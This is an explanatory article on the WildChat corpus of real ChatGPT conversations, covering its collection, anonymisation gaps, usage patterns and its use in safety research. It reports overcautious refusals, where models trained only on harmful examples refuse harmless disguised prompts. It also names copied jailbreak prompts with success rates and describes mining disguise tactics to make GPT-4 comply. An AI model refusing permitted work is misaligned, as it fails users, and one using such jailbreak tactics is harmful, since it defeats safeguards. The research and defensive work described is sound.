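# WildChat: a public corpus of real conversations with ChatGPT

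## How the conversations were collected, anonymised and released

WildChat is a public corpus of real conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT models, which power ChatGPT. Researchers at Cornell University and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built it by offering visitors two free online chatbots in exchange for permission to publish what they typed. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a paper presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), describes WildChat-1M, which holds 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, continues to 31 July 2025.

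When the project began, chatbots already had hundreds of millions of users, but almost nobody outside the companies that ran them could see what those users asked. The companies publish summaries of how people use their chatbots. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, a study of the stories people generate with WildChat's chatbots, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) point out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic material, though journalists and earlier researchers have found a lot of it. The companies may have folded it into a broader category such as content creation, but outsiders cannot check without the logs.

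Zhao and colleagues also had a more practical gap in mind. Developers turn a raw language model into a usable chatbot partly by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. The companies mostly kept those examples to themselves too, so academics used substitutes. The figures below come from Zhao and colleagues' comparison. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply.

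| Collection | Origin of the prompts | Conversations | Mean turns | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model generated them | 52,002 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Dolly | Experts wrote them | 15,011 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced contributors wrote them | 46,283 | 2.34 | 11 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users chose chats to share | 94,145 | 3.51 | 41 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors typed them into a chatbot site | 1,000,000 | 2.02 | 65 |
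| WildChat-1M | Visitors typed them into two free chatbots | 1,039,785 | 2.54 | 68 |

The only comparable corpus was LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large record of live use that another team released at about the same time. Its conversations come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of anonymous models and vote for the better one. Gupta and colleagues suspect that this game-like setting changes what people type. User messages average 296 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) in WildChat, against 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. English accounts for 53% of turns in WildChat and 78% in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

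### From a web page to a conversation

The conversations took place on two pages on Hugging Face Spaces, a hosting service for small machine-learning applications. One page ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Neither asked for an account or, according to Ai2's website for the dataset, any personal information. The researchers suspended the GPT-4 page from July to October 2023 for budget reasons. GPT-4 models supplied about 24% of the conversations.

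Visitors first saw a user agreement. Under it, the researchers could collect messages, replies and technical details of the device and connection, and use them for research, improving the service and developing products. They could also publish the data, share it with third parties and keep it as long as necessary. Visitors who accepted then saw a pop-up that dealt only with publication, where clicking OK meant agreeing that "my data may be published or shared". The chat window opened only after they clicked OK.

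When the visitor typed a message and pressed "Run", the server recorded the text, the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies a connection on the internet) and the request headers. These headers, which a browser sends with every request, gave the browser version and preferred languages.

Each new message went to the model with the whole conversation so far, and the server stored each of these turns as a separate record. If a visitor asked for a poem and then for a shorter one, the first record would hold the request and the poem, and the second would hold both of those plus the new request and the shorter poem. To rebuild the conversation, the researchers looked for records whose history matched an earlier record and whose IP address and headers agreed. They relaxed the address condition where necessary because some users' addresses changed partway through, probably when a connection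 dropped. Headers depend on the device and rarely changed.

This matching turned 2,713,695 turns into 1,054,528 conversations. About 59% of the published conversations have just one turn, so it is the remainder that depends on the matching being right. The researchers held back 14,743 conversations for WildBench, a set of test tasks for comparing models, which left 1,039,785 conversations and 2,639,415 turns for release. (One passage of the paper gives 1,009,245 conversations, but the subtraction and the paper's own table both yield the higher number.)

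### Removing names, hiding addresses

People put personal information (PII) into their prompts, and Zhao and colleagues tried to remove it before release. Their targets included names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses. They used Presidio, Microsoft's framework for finding and masking such information, together with spaCy, a language-processing library that identifies names in text, and their own rules. The paper lists ten languages in which they did this, which make up at least 85% of the turns: English, Chinese, Russian, French, Spanish, German, Portuguese, Italian, Japanese and Korean. It gives no assurance that personal information was removed from text in the corpus's other 58 languages.

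The researchers looked up each IP address in a geographic database and kept only the country and the state or region. They then hashed the address, replacing it with a fixed code that hides the original. The same address always produces the same code, so anyone who downloads the corpus can link conversations from one household's address, even if they took place a year apart.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher could link one user's conversations through the hashed IP address and the request headers, although the dataset does not provide these links. Later in the paper they write that tracing a conversation back to an individual is not feasible. That is harder to accept. Linking conversations does not by itself identify the user, but if anonymisation missed a real name in one conversation, that name can be connected to every other conversation with the same hashed address.

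The code identifies people only roughly. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), who compared WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, warn that one person who changes network or device may appear as several people, and that several people behind one address may appear as one. To exclude shared networks, they removed every code with more than three countries, states or languages, or with more than 161 conversations, which cut 3,099 codes and 677,000 conversations from the later release. Gupta and colleagues tried to correct for one person appearing as several. They merged codes from the same state when the prompts were nearly the same, which reduced 12,947 hashed addresses to about 10,000 estimated people. Moving from home to a café therefore did not necessarily prevent a user's conversations from being linked.

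Dropping the codes altogether would have solved only part of the problem, judging by *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026). The team took 172,509 conversations from the later release and grouped them into 25,357 users by hashed address and headers. They then treated the most recent quarter of the data as anonymous and tried to match it to earlier conversations using only the wording of the prompts. At a setting that wrongly matched 10% of the users with no earlier history, the method correctly matched up to about 10% of the users who did have one, in at least one conversation each. That success rate is modest, and the texts were short (the median conversation has 45 words from the user), but the prompts still carry some of the information that the hashing was meant to hide. The software that the team tried for rewriting prompts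 barely lowered the rate.

### What the cleaning missed

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough check on the removal of personal information. It uses a sample of 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, leaving out those that began with the same 20 characters as another and those where the user typed fewer than 20 characters in all. The sample includes at most one conversation per hashed address. This limit keeps a few very heavy users from dominating, so the results reflect WildChat's users more than the corpus as a whole.

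The team then labelled the conversations in three ways. A detector from Microsoft's Azure service searched the text for more than 20 types of personal information. GPT-4 sorted each conversation by task, using 21 categories that the researchers had developed by reading 300 conversations. It also marked sensitive topics, including health, sex, personal relationships, job and visa applications, and money. To check GPT-4, the researchers read 20 conversations for every label it had assigned. Its mean accuracy was 89.2% for tasks and 87% for topics, after they discarded one topic that scored below 70%. They also excluded three tasks that scored below 70%. These checks covered only labels that GPT-4 had applied, so they could catch wrong labels but not sensitive conversations that it missed.

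After the maintainers' own cleaning, the Azure detector still flagged personal information in over 70% of the queries. Personal information also appeared where one might not expect it, including in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit or debug code. Almost 15% of queries mentioned sensitive matters, such as sexual preferences or drug use, that fall outside the usual categories of personal information.

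The 70% figure is easy to misread because most of the detections are names of people and organisations. Many of these names belong to characters in stories, and a company's name is often public and identifies nobody. The detector also made mistakes with computer code, such as reading "object.id" as a web address. Mireshghallah and colleagues removed several categories with high error rates, including passport numbers, although one hit in that category was a real passport number. They kept the category for international bank account numbers, even though none of the hits was a bank account number, because most were access tokens, the secret strings that give a program access to an online service. The rarer categories matter more for actual harm. When the researchers read the detected email and street addresses, almost all the labels were correct, and many of the addresses belonged to real people.

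The study also found that Presidio, which relies on rules, often overlooked personal information in untidy formatting, which is how people type. A question about how much cannabis to put in milk contains no name or number for any detector to catch, but the person who asked it might not want it attached to them. The same goes for an erotic story written on request or a private email pasted in for help with a reply. The study doesn't establish what share of WildChat's users exposed something that could hurt them, but it is surely well below 70% and still too large to ignore.

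Masking names has also become a weaker protection since 2023. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether AI models with web search could identify the speakers in 822 invented interviews modelled on real people with a public presence. When they masked the names in a sample of the interviews that the models had identified, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. Wen and Li list WildChat among the datasets that rely on this sort of masking, but they did not test it. Their rate should not be applied to it, because their interviews cover the working life of someone who can be found online, over eight rounds of questions. The concern is mainly with the long, personal conversations in the corpus, since a short request to fix a spreadsheet formula offers far less to search for.

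Mireshghallah and colleagues notified the maintainers before publication. According to Gupta and colleagues, the maintainers then took steps to scrub the additional information. Maria Antoniak co-wrote both papers, so she is in a good position to know. But neither paper describes how much was scrubbed, and Mireshghallah and colleagues had examined only 5,000 of the million conversations. Correcting the public version also doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded.

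### What the visitors agreed to

On paper, the consent is broad. Users clicked twice to agree, the second time to publication alone, which is more than most websites ask for. Mireshghallah and colleagues preferred WildChat to ShareGPT partly because the people in ShareGPT had not consented to the collection of their chats for research. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless wonder how many visitors read the agreement or understood what it implied. Someone who wanted free GPT-4 in 2023 had every reason to click through quickly, and could hardly have foreseen that a model with search tools would read the transcript three years later.

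Later researchers rely heavily on the consent users gave with those clicks. Because the data was already public, Gupta and colleagues did not seek approval from their university's ethics board. They justify their study by the users' explicit consent and the need to know what people do with these tools. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, treat the corpus as sensitive and report only aggregate patterns, which is more careful than the licence requires.

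Consent is weakest for people who never visited the site, because a visitor can't agree on behalf of a colleague whose email they paste in. Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Story*, searched an earlier release of 650,000 conversations for prompts with several types of personal information and noticed journalists drafting articles. By comparing the chatbot's drafts with published stories, they traced 78 conversations to two news agencies. About 9% of the source material in those prompts was potentially private correspondence. One journalist, who had clicked OK twice to consent, pasted in an entire WhatsApp conversation with a source who had not been asked and presumably never knew. It included the source's phone number and details of their children's health.

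The maintainers removed these conversations from the public version after Brigham and colleagues reported them. That was a reasonable response, but it depends on an outsider happening to notice the problem. The team identified the newsrooms from the published articles, without needing an IP address or a staff member's name, so hashing could not have prevented it.

### The releases

The version of WildChat that most people download omits conversations classed as toxic, so it is smaller than the headline figures. The maintainers ran two automatic classifiers, OpenAI Moderation and Detoxify, and counted a conversation as toxic if either one flagged any part of it. A separate "Full" version keeps these conversations. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), who used both releases to train simulated users in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, counted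 837,989 conversations in the open WildChat-1M, about 202,000 fewer than Zhao and colleagues describe.

The open version of WildChat-4.8M has 3,199,860 conversations, and the maintainers removed another 1.54 million as toxic. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025), a study of programmers' chats, reports that it has 5.2 million turns in 76 languages. Two newer models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, account for 90% of the conversations. The open version also contains much of the earlier release, WildChat-1M, so adding the two counts would count many conversations twice. After removing duplicates, Suh and colleagues found 758,979 conversations that also appear in WildChat-1M and 2,110,103 that do not. A good part of the later growth comes from large numbers of near-identical, templated prompts sent as if to a programming interface.

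WildChat's terms of use became less restrictive over time. Zhao and colleagues released their corpus under the ImpACT licence, which Ai2 wrote. Hicke and Tomlinson give the licence of WildChat-4.8M as ODC-By, a standard licence for open data. Ai2's *Making a switch*, a post about the same change for its Dolma text collection, explains that ODC-By lets anyone copy, share and alter the data and build new works from it, provided they credit the source, and that the new works need not carry the same licence. The conversations people had in WildChat can therefore be reused in other datasets and products, whose makers are required only to credit the corpus.

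Gupta and colleagues report that collection was still going on in June 2026, with a free GPT-5 chatbot in place of the older ones. The public data lags behind collection. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (November 2026), a study of how users question chatbots' answers, still uses the release that ends on 31 July 2025.

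## What people used the chatbot for, and whom they represent

The conversations in WildChat-1M came from 204,736 IP addresses. By location, the United States accounts for 21.6%, Russia for 15.6%, China for 10% and Hong Kong for 4.6%. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, China or Hong Kong, so a free page that required no account had an obvious appeal there. After English, the most common languages are Chinese, with 13% of turns, and Russian, with 12%. Zhao and colleagues counted a language only if it appeared in more than 100 user prompts. Only 3.7% of conversations go beyond ten turns.

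Users mixed languages within a sentence, did not say what they wanted, and changed the subject abruptly. One user asked whether it was wrong to feel depressed, then asked in the next message for PHP code to share a bill.

Zhao and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on the opening messages of a sample of English conversations. It classified 61.9% as "assisting or creative writing", 13.6% as analysis and explaining decisions, 6.7% as coding, 6.3% as factual information and 6.1% as mathematical reasoning. The largest category appears to combine fiction with ordinary help with writing, and the percentages count conversations rather than people, so they don't show that most users wanted stories.

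In a random sample of conversations, writing stories was the most common task. When Mireshghallah and colleagues took only one conversation per address, it came fifth, after explaining something, finding information, writing code and editing text, in that order. A few people who use the chatbot far more often than most account for the difference.

### The stories

To study this fiction, Gupta and colleagues first used a word list to exclude English conversations unlikely to contain any, then had an OpenAI model check the first three exchanges of the rest. The model found requests for fiction in 195,271 of 573,453 conversations, or 34%. The researchers' definition is broad and includes roleplay and "what if" questions about television characters. The three of them also labelled 300 conversations by hand. By those labels, the model was correct in 97% of the cases it marked as fiction, and it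 found 94% of the fiction.

About half of the fiction is fanfiction, and 27% is sexually explicit. The 27% figure is probably too low, since the model missed nearly a third of the explicit conversations in the hand-labelled sample.

Counting only one conversation per user lowers the share of fiction from 34% to 7.1%. Two percent of the people who asked for fiction, about 200 people by the team's estimate, produced more than 80% of it. The most prolific user spent months on a fan version of the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, starting almost the same scene thousands of times and often stopping mid-sentence for the model to continue. Another had more than 900 conversations over eleven months, switching between time-travel stories, fake news articles and text about the actor Matthew Broderick, who appears in over 200 of the conversations.

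Gupta and colleagues think many of these users enjoy the repetition and are not simply dissatisfied with the last attempt, though the logs are not enough to tell. The prompts take some effort to write, with a median opening message of 103 words. Anyone who samples WildChat at random to learn how people write fiction with chatbots will mostly learn about those 200 people.

In *WildVis*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe a website where anyone can search the conversations by keyword, country, language or hashed IP address, and see a sample on a map that places similar opening messages close together. They intend it for exploring the data, not for final counts.

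### What counts as toxic

The two classifiers used to label toxicity in WildChat often give different results. Zhao and colleagues report that Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns and OpenAI Moderation flagged 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. Detoxify alone flagged 4.39%, and Moderation alone flagged 2.32%. At least one flagged 10.46% (the parts add up to 10.44% because of rounding), so both flagged about 36% of the turns that either one flagged.

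Zhao and colleagues read some of the turns on which the classifiers disagreed and judged most of them toxic. If they are right, each classifier misses many toxic turns, and using both was sensible. But they don't give figures for this check, and they set Detoxify to flag anything that scored above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher threshold would have produced a lower toxicity rate.

The flagged share is higher for conversations than for turns, because one flagged turn is enough to flag a whole conversation. The open version of WildChat-1M leaves out about 19% of conversations.

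"Toxic" is a misleading word for much of what the maintainers left out. Sexual content accounts for 88.51% of the user turns that Moderation flagged, and by Gupta and colleagues' counts, 71% of the toxic English conversations involve fiction. The label therefore applies to erotic stories far more often than to, say, requests for help with a crime. Leaving out the toxic conversations also removes about a third of the fiction, which makes up 34% of the English conversations in the full corpus but only about 27% of those not labelled toxic.

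The chatbot's replies became less toxic over time. In April and May 2023, the classifiers flagged a larger share of replies than of user messages. After June, the rate for replies fell sharply below the rate for user messages and kept declining. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to OpenAI's 27 June update to its models. That is plausible, but their evidence is the timing, and the mix of models changed at almost the same time because the GPT-4 page closed in July.

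### Copied jailbreaks

Some users tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Many pasted exact copies of prompts circulating online. Zhao and colleagues counted how often the seven most prominent ones appeared.

| Jailbreak prompt | Success rate | Users | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailMommy | 71.16% | 45 | 274 |
| NsfwGPT | 68.34% | 294 | 1,684 |
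| EroticaChan | 65.91% | 88 | 883 |
| Narotica | 61.82% | 211 | 3,903 |
| 4chan user | 60.78% | 56 | 408 |
| Alphabreak | 38.42% | 72 | 356 |
| Do Anything Now | 15.83% | 531 | 2,337 |

These add up to 9,845 uses, which is not many in a corpus of a million conversations. Heavy users raise this total too, as the 211 people who tried "Narotica" used it an average of about 18 times each.

"Success" in the table means that at least one of the two toxicity classifiers flagged the reply. This is a reasonable test for prompts that ask for erotica, but a poor one for most others. Polite instructions for making a weapon could easily count as a failure because they contain nothing obscene. Mireshghallah and colleagues saw many jailbreaks in which people tried to extract phone numbers or personal addresses, and a reply that simply gave the address could also count as a failure. A refusal that repeats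 an obscene request, meanwhile, might be flagged and counted as a success.

The table therefore doesn't show that "JailMommy" was more than four times as effective as "Do Anything Now". The latter is a general-purpose jailbreak, and people could use it to get forbidden answers that neither classifier was built to detect.

### How typical the users are

WildChat covers a wide range of requests. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, on different collections of conversations and measured how well each copy could predict the opening prompts in the other collections. The copy trained on WildChat predicted the prompts in Open Assistant and ShareGPT better than any other copy except those trained on those two collections. But a corpus can include many kinds of requests and still have them in badly unrepresentative proportions.

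WildChat's creators expected the data to be somewhat skewed. They point out that Hugging Face attracts people who work in computing, that links to the chatbots spread through several Reddit forums, and that anonymity may have drawn people who wanted to type things they would avoid on a site that requires registration. Gupta and colleagues add that the pages lacked the usage limits of an ordinary ChatGPT account, which would suit someone who wants to request the same story many times.

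Hicke and Tomlinson measured the distortion. Their comparison group was 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, chosen to represent both occasional and frequent users well. A language model sorted each conversation by subject and by intent, such as looking up a fact or generating text. The researchers then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups, which is zero when the groups have the same proportion of conversations in each category and rises as the proportions differ more.

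WildChat's conversations were more like those of the most active Copilot users than those of the least active. Their divergence from the conversations of users who appeared on at least 26 days was 0.26 for intent and 0.19 for subject, compared with 0.34 and 0.28 for users who appeared on ten days or fewer.

| Subject | Copilot, least active | Copilot, most active | WildChat, least active | WildChat, most active |
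|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Even people who visited WildChat's pages on only a few days had the interests of enthusiasts. They asked for code nearly three times as often as Copilot's occasional users and hardly ever asked about holidays or household repairs. WildChat's users resemble Copilot's most active users more than its occasional ones, but they still differ substantially from the most active users, for example in their use of the chatbot for creative writing.

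Copilot is an imperfect comparison because it belongs to a search engine. At the start of the study period, 62% of its conversations were simple lookups, and another 5% were attempts to open a particular website. Some of the gap therefore reflects the difference between a search engine and a chatbot.

Collections of ordinary ChatGPT use have nevertheless produced similar findings. Rutgers University's *A year of what people ask AI* covers 3.4 million conversations that 65,689 American adults shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health is the largest of its 28 subjects, at 10.2% of conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries. Health was the largest subject there too, at 10.1%. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) found that practical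 guidance, seeking information and writing make up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming makes up a relatively small share.

The Rutgers panel and the 300 donors are volunteers, not random samples, and the studies cover different dates and define their subjects differently. Still, a WildChat-based estimate of how often people ask chatbots about their health would probably be about half the right figure.

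Part of the reason may be that WildChat's users knew strangers could read what they typed. Karnam and colleagues call this observer effect a basic limitation of the corpus. Someone with a worrying symptom had good reason to close the consent pop-up and go elsewhere, although it evidently did not deter people seeking erotica.

### Prompts sent by programs

Hicke and Tomlinson used WildChat conversations only up to August 2024, because templated prompts take up much of the corpus after that. These prompts repeat the same instructions thousands of times with different text attached. They counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters. They found 774 templates, and the conversations that use them make up 39% of the open version of WildChat-4.8M.

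The most common template, which appears in 200,698 conversations, is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for a mobile game. The second most common, which appears in 145,547, is a request for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. It is the only one of the top ten that does not belong to the later surges. Other templates are for screening job advertisements or translating recipes into French.

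Suh and colleagues used a more aggressive filter, which dropped every conversation whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the corpus. It removed 76% of the English conversations that were new in WildChat-4.8M, cutting them from 1,016,665 to 247,830, and 36% of the English conversations in WildChat-1M. An ordinary request such as "write a short story about a man" is already seven words long, so the filter can remove conversations that don't use a template, and 76% is likely an overestimate. Hicke and Tomlinson's 39% is likely an underestimate, as they acknowledge, because their definition misses templates that are short or that vary near the beginning.

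The first release is cleaner, but *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports a single template in 81,196 of that release's conversations. It is probably the Midjourney template, which Deng and colleagues also noticed as a separate cluster on their map. If Zhao and colleagues' classifier treated those requests as creative writing, the template may account for a noticeable part of the 61.9%.

Removing repeated text can also remove real people. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a filter that discarded 5,777 accounts as scripted because their messages kept repeating the same passages. That filter would also discard someone who typed the same story opening by hand thousands of times. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) deleted every conversation that mentioned any of four *Doki Doki Literature Club!* characters to remove one prolific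 user. That makes sense for training a simulated user, but researchers studying compulsive chatbot use would want to keep that person's conversations.

### Following the same people over time

WildChat is weakest as a record of how individuals change. Karnam and colleagues counted 2,641,054 users in WildChat-4.8M, treating each hashed address as one user. Nearly 95% had only one conversation, and just 837 had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Those 837 users averaged 2.6 turns per conversation, compared with 6.0 for the people who donated their ChatGPT histories.

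Programs probably account for some of the one-time visitors. WildChat-1M has about five conversations per address, while WildChat-4.8M has fewer than two. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the number of apparent users rose sharply, and the share of returning ones fell, during the surges in templated prompts. Many of the apparent new users may therefore be automated requests from changing addresses.

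The corpus still has enough regular users for some studies of individual habits. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 users of the first release through about 140,000 conversations. They separated the wording of each opening request from the task itself, so that "please write me a" could count as a habit whether the user wanted a poem or a cover letter. Most people settled into their own ways of asking within a handful of conversations, though some experimented again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Users whose early wording was more varied also kept using the chatbot longer, but it's impossible to tell from the data whether the variety was the cause.

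Hicke and Tomlinson found much the same persistence in Copilot's private logs, which identify returning users more reliably through account logins and cookies. Copilot's future heavy users already behaved differently in their first conversations, and average behavior changed over time mostly because new users arrived with different habits. Agreement between two such different populations is good evidence that the persistence is real. However, Copilot users narrowed their range of tasks and subjects over time by roughly 10% to 30%, while all but the most active WildChat users broadened theirs.

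Gupta and colleagues accept that WildChat does not represent ChatGPT's users but argue that it is probably the best public dataset. A better one is hard to name because the more representative collections are closed. Microsoft cannot release the Copilot conversations, Rutgers University publishes only totals, and Karnam and colleagues will delete their donated histories within three years of finishing the project. Outsiders can use those collections to correct WildChat's proportions but can't read the conversations.

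## Safety training and moderation built on the conversations

Companies do not share the examples they use to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, the public alternatives contained few jailbreaks. WildChat contains thousands among its toxic conversations. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, Ai2 and two other universities, describes a way to turn these jailbreaks into training data.

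### Mining the disguises

The team started with the single-turn conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M where OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged the prompt or the reply. To remove undisguised requests, they sent every prompt to a small open model with light safety training and kept only those that drew a harmful reply, assuming the model would refuse an undisguised request. This left about 16,850 prompts, 8,981 of them from WildChat.

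The researchers read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics, or ways of disguising a request so that a model is less likely to refuse it. For every prompt, GPT-4 then wrote down what the user actually wanted and separately listed the tactics used, including any the researchers had not defined. After the team merged tactics with similar definitions, 5,688 remained. WildChat supplied 3,903 of them and LMSYS-Chat-1M 2,526, with some overlap, while an older collection of 666 jailbreak templates yielded only 510. So although many WildChat users pasted in the same few famous jailbreaks, others found many different ways to disguise their requests.

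Many of the tactics probably come from people who wanted erotica, since most of what this classifier flagged in WildChat is sexual. Their origin is a minor limitation, because the team separated the tactics from the original requests so that they could be attached to others. A bigger gap is that the team used only single-turn conversations, which excludes users who got the model to comply gradually over several messages.

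To make a new jailbreak, the researchers had a language model rewrite a plain harmful request using a few randomly chosen tactics. Two filters discarded rewrites that were off topic or no longer harmful. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, this method got GPT-4 to comply with 79.9%, barely more than the 78.6% for PAIR, an earlier automated method. But it found a wider variety of jailbreaks, with a success rate of 60.1% to PAIR's 44.9% when each had 30 tries and the rate was averaged over targets of one to five distinct jailbreaks. Variety matters in training data because a model trained on only one kind of jailbreak may learn to recognise only that kind.

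### Harmless look-alikes

The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 prompts, each with a reply for the model to imitate.

| | Harmful, with a refusal | Harmless, with a helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Disguised request | 82,728 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote the direct requests in WildJailbreak, and GPT-3.5 wrote the replies. The team then disguised each request using two to seven tactics taken from WildChat's users.

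The harmless direct prompts use alarming words or touch on sensitive subjects. One asks how to eliminate the risk of bacteria in raw sushi. The harmless disguised prompts are framed as oddly as jailbreaks but make innocent requests. If every oddly framed prompt in the training data ended in a refusal, the easiest rule for a model to learn would be to refuse them all. That would be a serious nuisance for people who use chatbots for roleplay, as many WildChat users did.

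The researchers tested this by fine-tuning copies of Llama-2 on 300,000 general examples, with refusals removed, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. They used XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, to measure needless refusals of direct prompts.

| Safety examples used | Complied with direct harmful requests | Complied with disguised harmful requests | Refused direct harmless requests | Refused disguised harmless requests |
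|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Direct only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |

The copy trained only on harmful examples refused 136 of the 250 harmless disguised prompts, compared with 4 for the copy trained on all four kinds. For direct prompts, the look-alikes made little difference (10.0% against 8.8%). The paper concludes that training on harmful examples alone makes models over-cautious, but its evidence comes almost entirely from disguised prompts.

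Training on all four kinds did little or no damage to general ability. The score on MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations and is marked out of ten, rose from 5.84 to 6.29. The win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

The 1.7% in the table understates how often the model complies with jailbreaks, because the team made those test prompts the same way as the training prompts. The older, handwritten jailbreak templates are a better test. Compliance with those fell from 66.0% to 14.0%, which is a big improvement, but the model still complied with about one in seven.

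### WildGuard's three questions

People who run a chatbot but can't retrain it can instead use a second model to block harmful prompts and replies. In *WildGuard*, an overlapping team, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), built an open model for this purpose. It classifies whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused.

The third question helps reveal when a chatbot refuses harmless requests. Suppose a user asks "How to kill a Python process?", meaning how to stop a running program. A good chatbot explains how, and an over-cautious one replies that it can't give instructions for violence. Both replies are harmless, so a tool that detects only harm can't distinguish them, and its owner won't learn that the chatbot is turning away programmers. A reply can also open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content anyway. *CourtGuard* (2026), a study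 of a different moderation system, found that reducing WildGuard's three labels to a single safe-or-unsafe verdict causes problems with such replies.

Rao and colleagues trained WildGuard on 86,759 items. Some are prompts alone and others are prompts with a reply.

| Origin of the items | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts disguised with the mined tactics | 40,356 | 46.5% |
| Synthetic direct prompts | 31,523 | 36.3% |
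| Prompts that people wrote for earlier safety datasets | 9,491 | 10.9% |
| Extra examples built around replies that are hard to classify | 3,501 | 4.0% |
| Prompts taken directly from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,888 | 2.2% |

By number of items, almost all of WildChat's influence comes through the disguises, but the 1,888 real prompts had a disproportionate effect. When the researchers left them out, WildGuard's score fell by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a test made of real people's messages to a chatbot, and hardly changed on the team's own synthetic test. This is a good reason to include real prompts even when synthetic ones are easy to produce. The result is more striking because OpenAI's moderation classifier, which itself does badly on ToxicChat, supplied the labels for these prompts.

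### How well WildGuard works

Most of the results for moderation models are F1 scores, which are high only if precision and recall are both high. For refusals, precision is the share of replies the model labels as refusals that actually are, and recall is the share of all refusals that the model finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), usually multiplied by 100.

The main refusal test has 449 replies to XSTest questions, of which 178 are refusals. A tool that labeled every reply a refusal would have perfect recall but only 40% precision, for an F1 of about 57. Searching for typical refusal phrases scored 71.0, the best earlier open model 74.3, WildGuard 92.8, and GPT-4, a paid model, 98.1.

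In a second experiment, Rao and colleagues used WildGuard as a filter around Tulu-2, an open chatbot. They replaced the chatbot's answer with a refusal whenever WildGuard flagged the prompt or the answer. The success rate of 2,000 disguised harmful prompts fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, and the filter blocked one of 250 harmless disguised prompts. Llama Guard 2, Meta's moderation model at the time, only reduced the success rate to 53.1%. One version of another open model, Aegis-Guard, reduced it to 12.4%, but with that filter the chatbot refused 16% of the harmless prompts.

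These jailbreaks came from WildJailbreak, so they draw on the same pool of tactics as WildGuard's training data. New tactics would probably succeed more than 2.4% of the time. The team's own test set, WildGuardTest, has a similar problem because its 1,725 exchanges come from the same generation process as the training data, although three people labelled each one independently. The labellers agreed only moderately on which replies were harmful, so some of WildGuard's apparent errors in identifying harmful replies may be matters of opinion.

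Rao and colleagues answer this concern with ten outside benchmarks, on which WildGuard averaged 86.1 for harmful prompts and 82.4 for harmful replies, slightly above GPT-4's 84.6 and 82.0. This evidence is fairly convincing for harmful prompts and replies, but less so for refusals, where the only outside benchmark was the set of 449 replies. The prompts in that set come from XSTest, but the WildGuard team generated the replies and collected the labels, and it had also modelled some of its training prompts on XSTest's categories.

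Newer moderation models have narrowly overtaken WildGuard. *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared WildGuard with models from 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Harmful prompts | Refusals | Harmful replies | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77.8 | 89.4 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 65.5 | – | 64.4 | – |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (4B, lenient setting) | 83.7 | 91.1 | 78.8 | 84.5 |
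| RealGuard (8B) | 82.8 | 90.3 | 81.6 | 84.9 |

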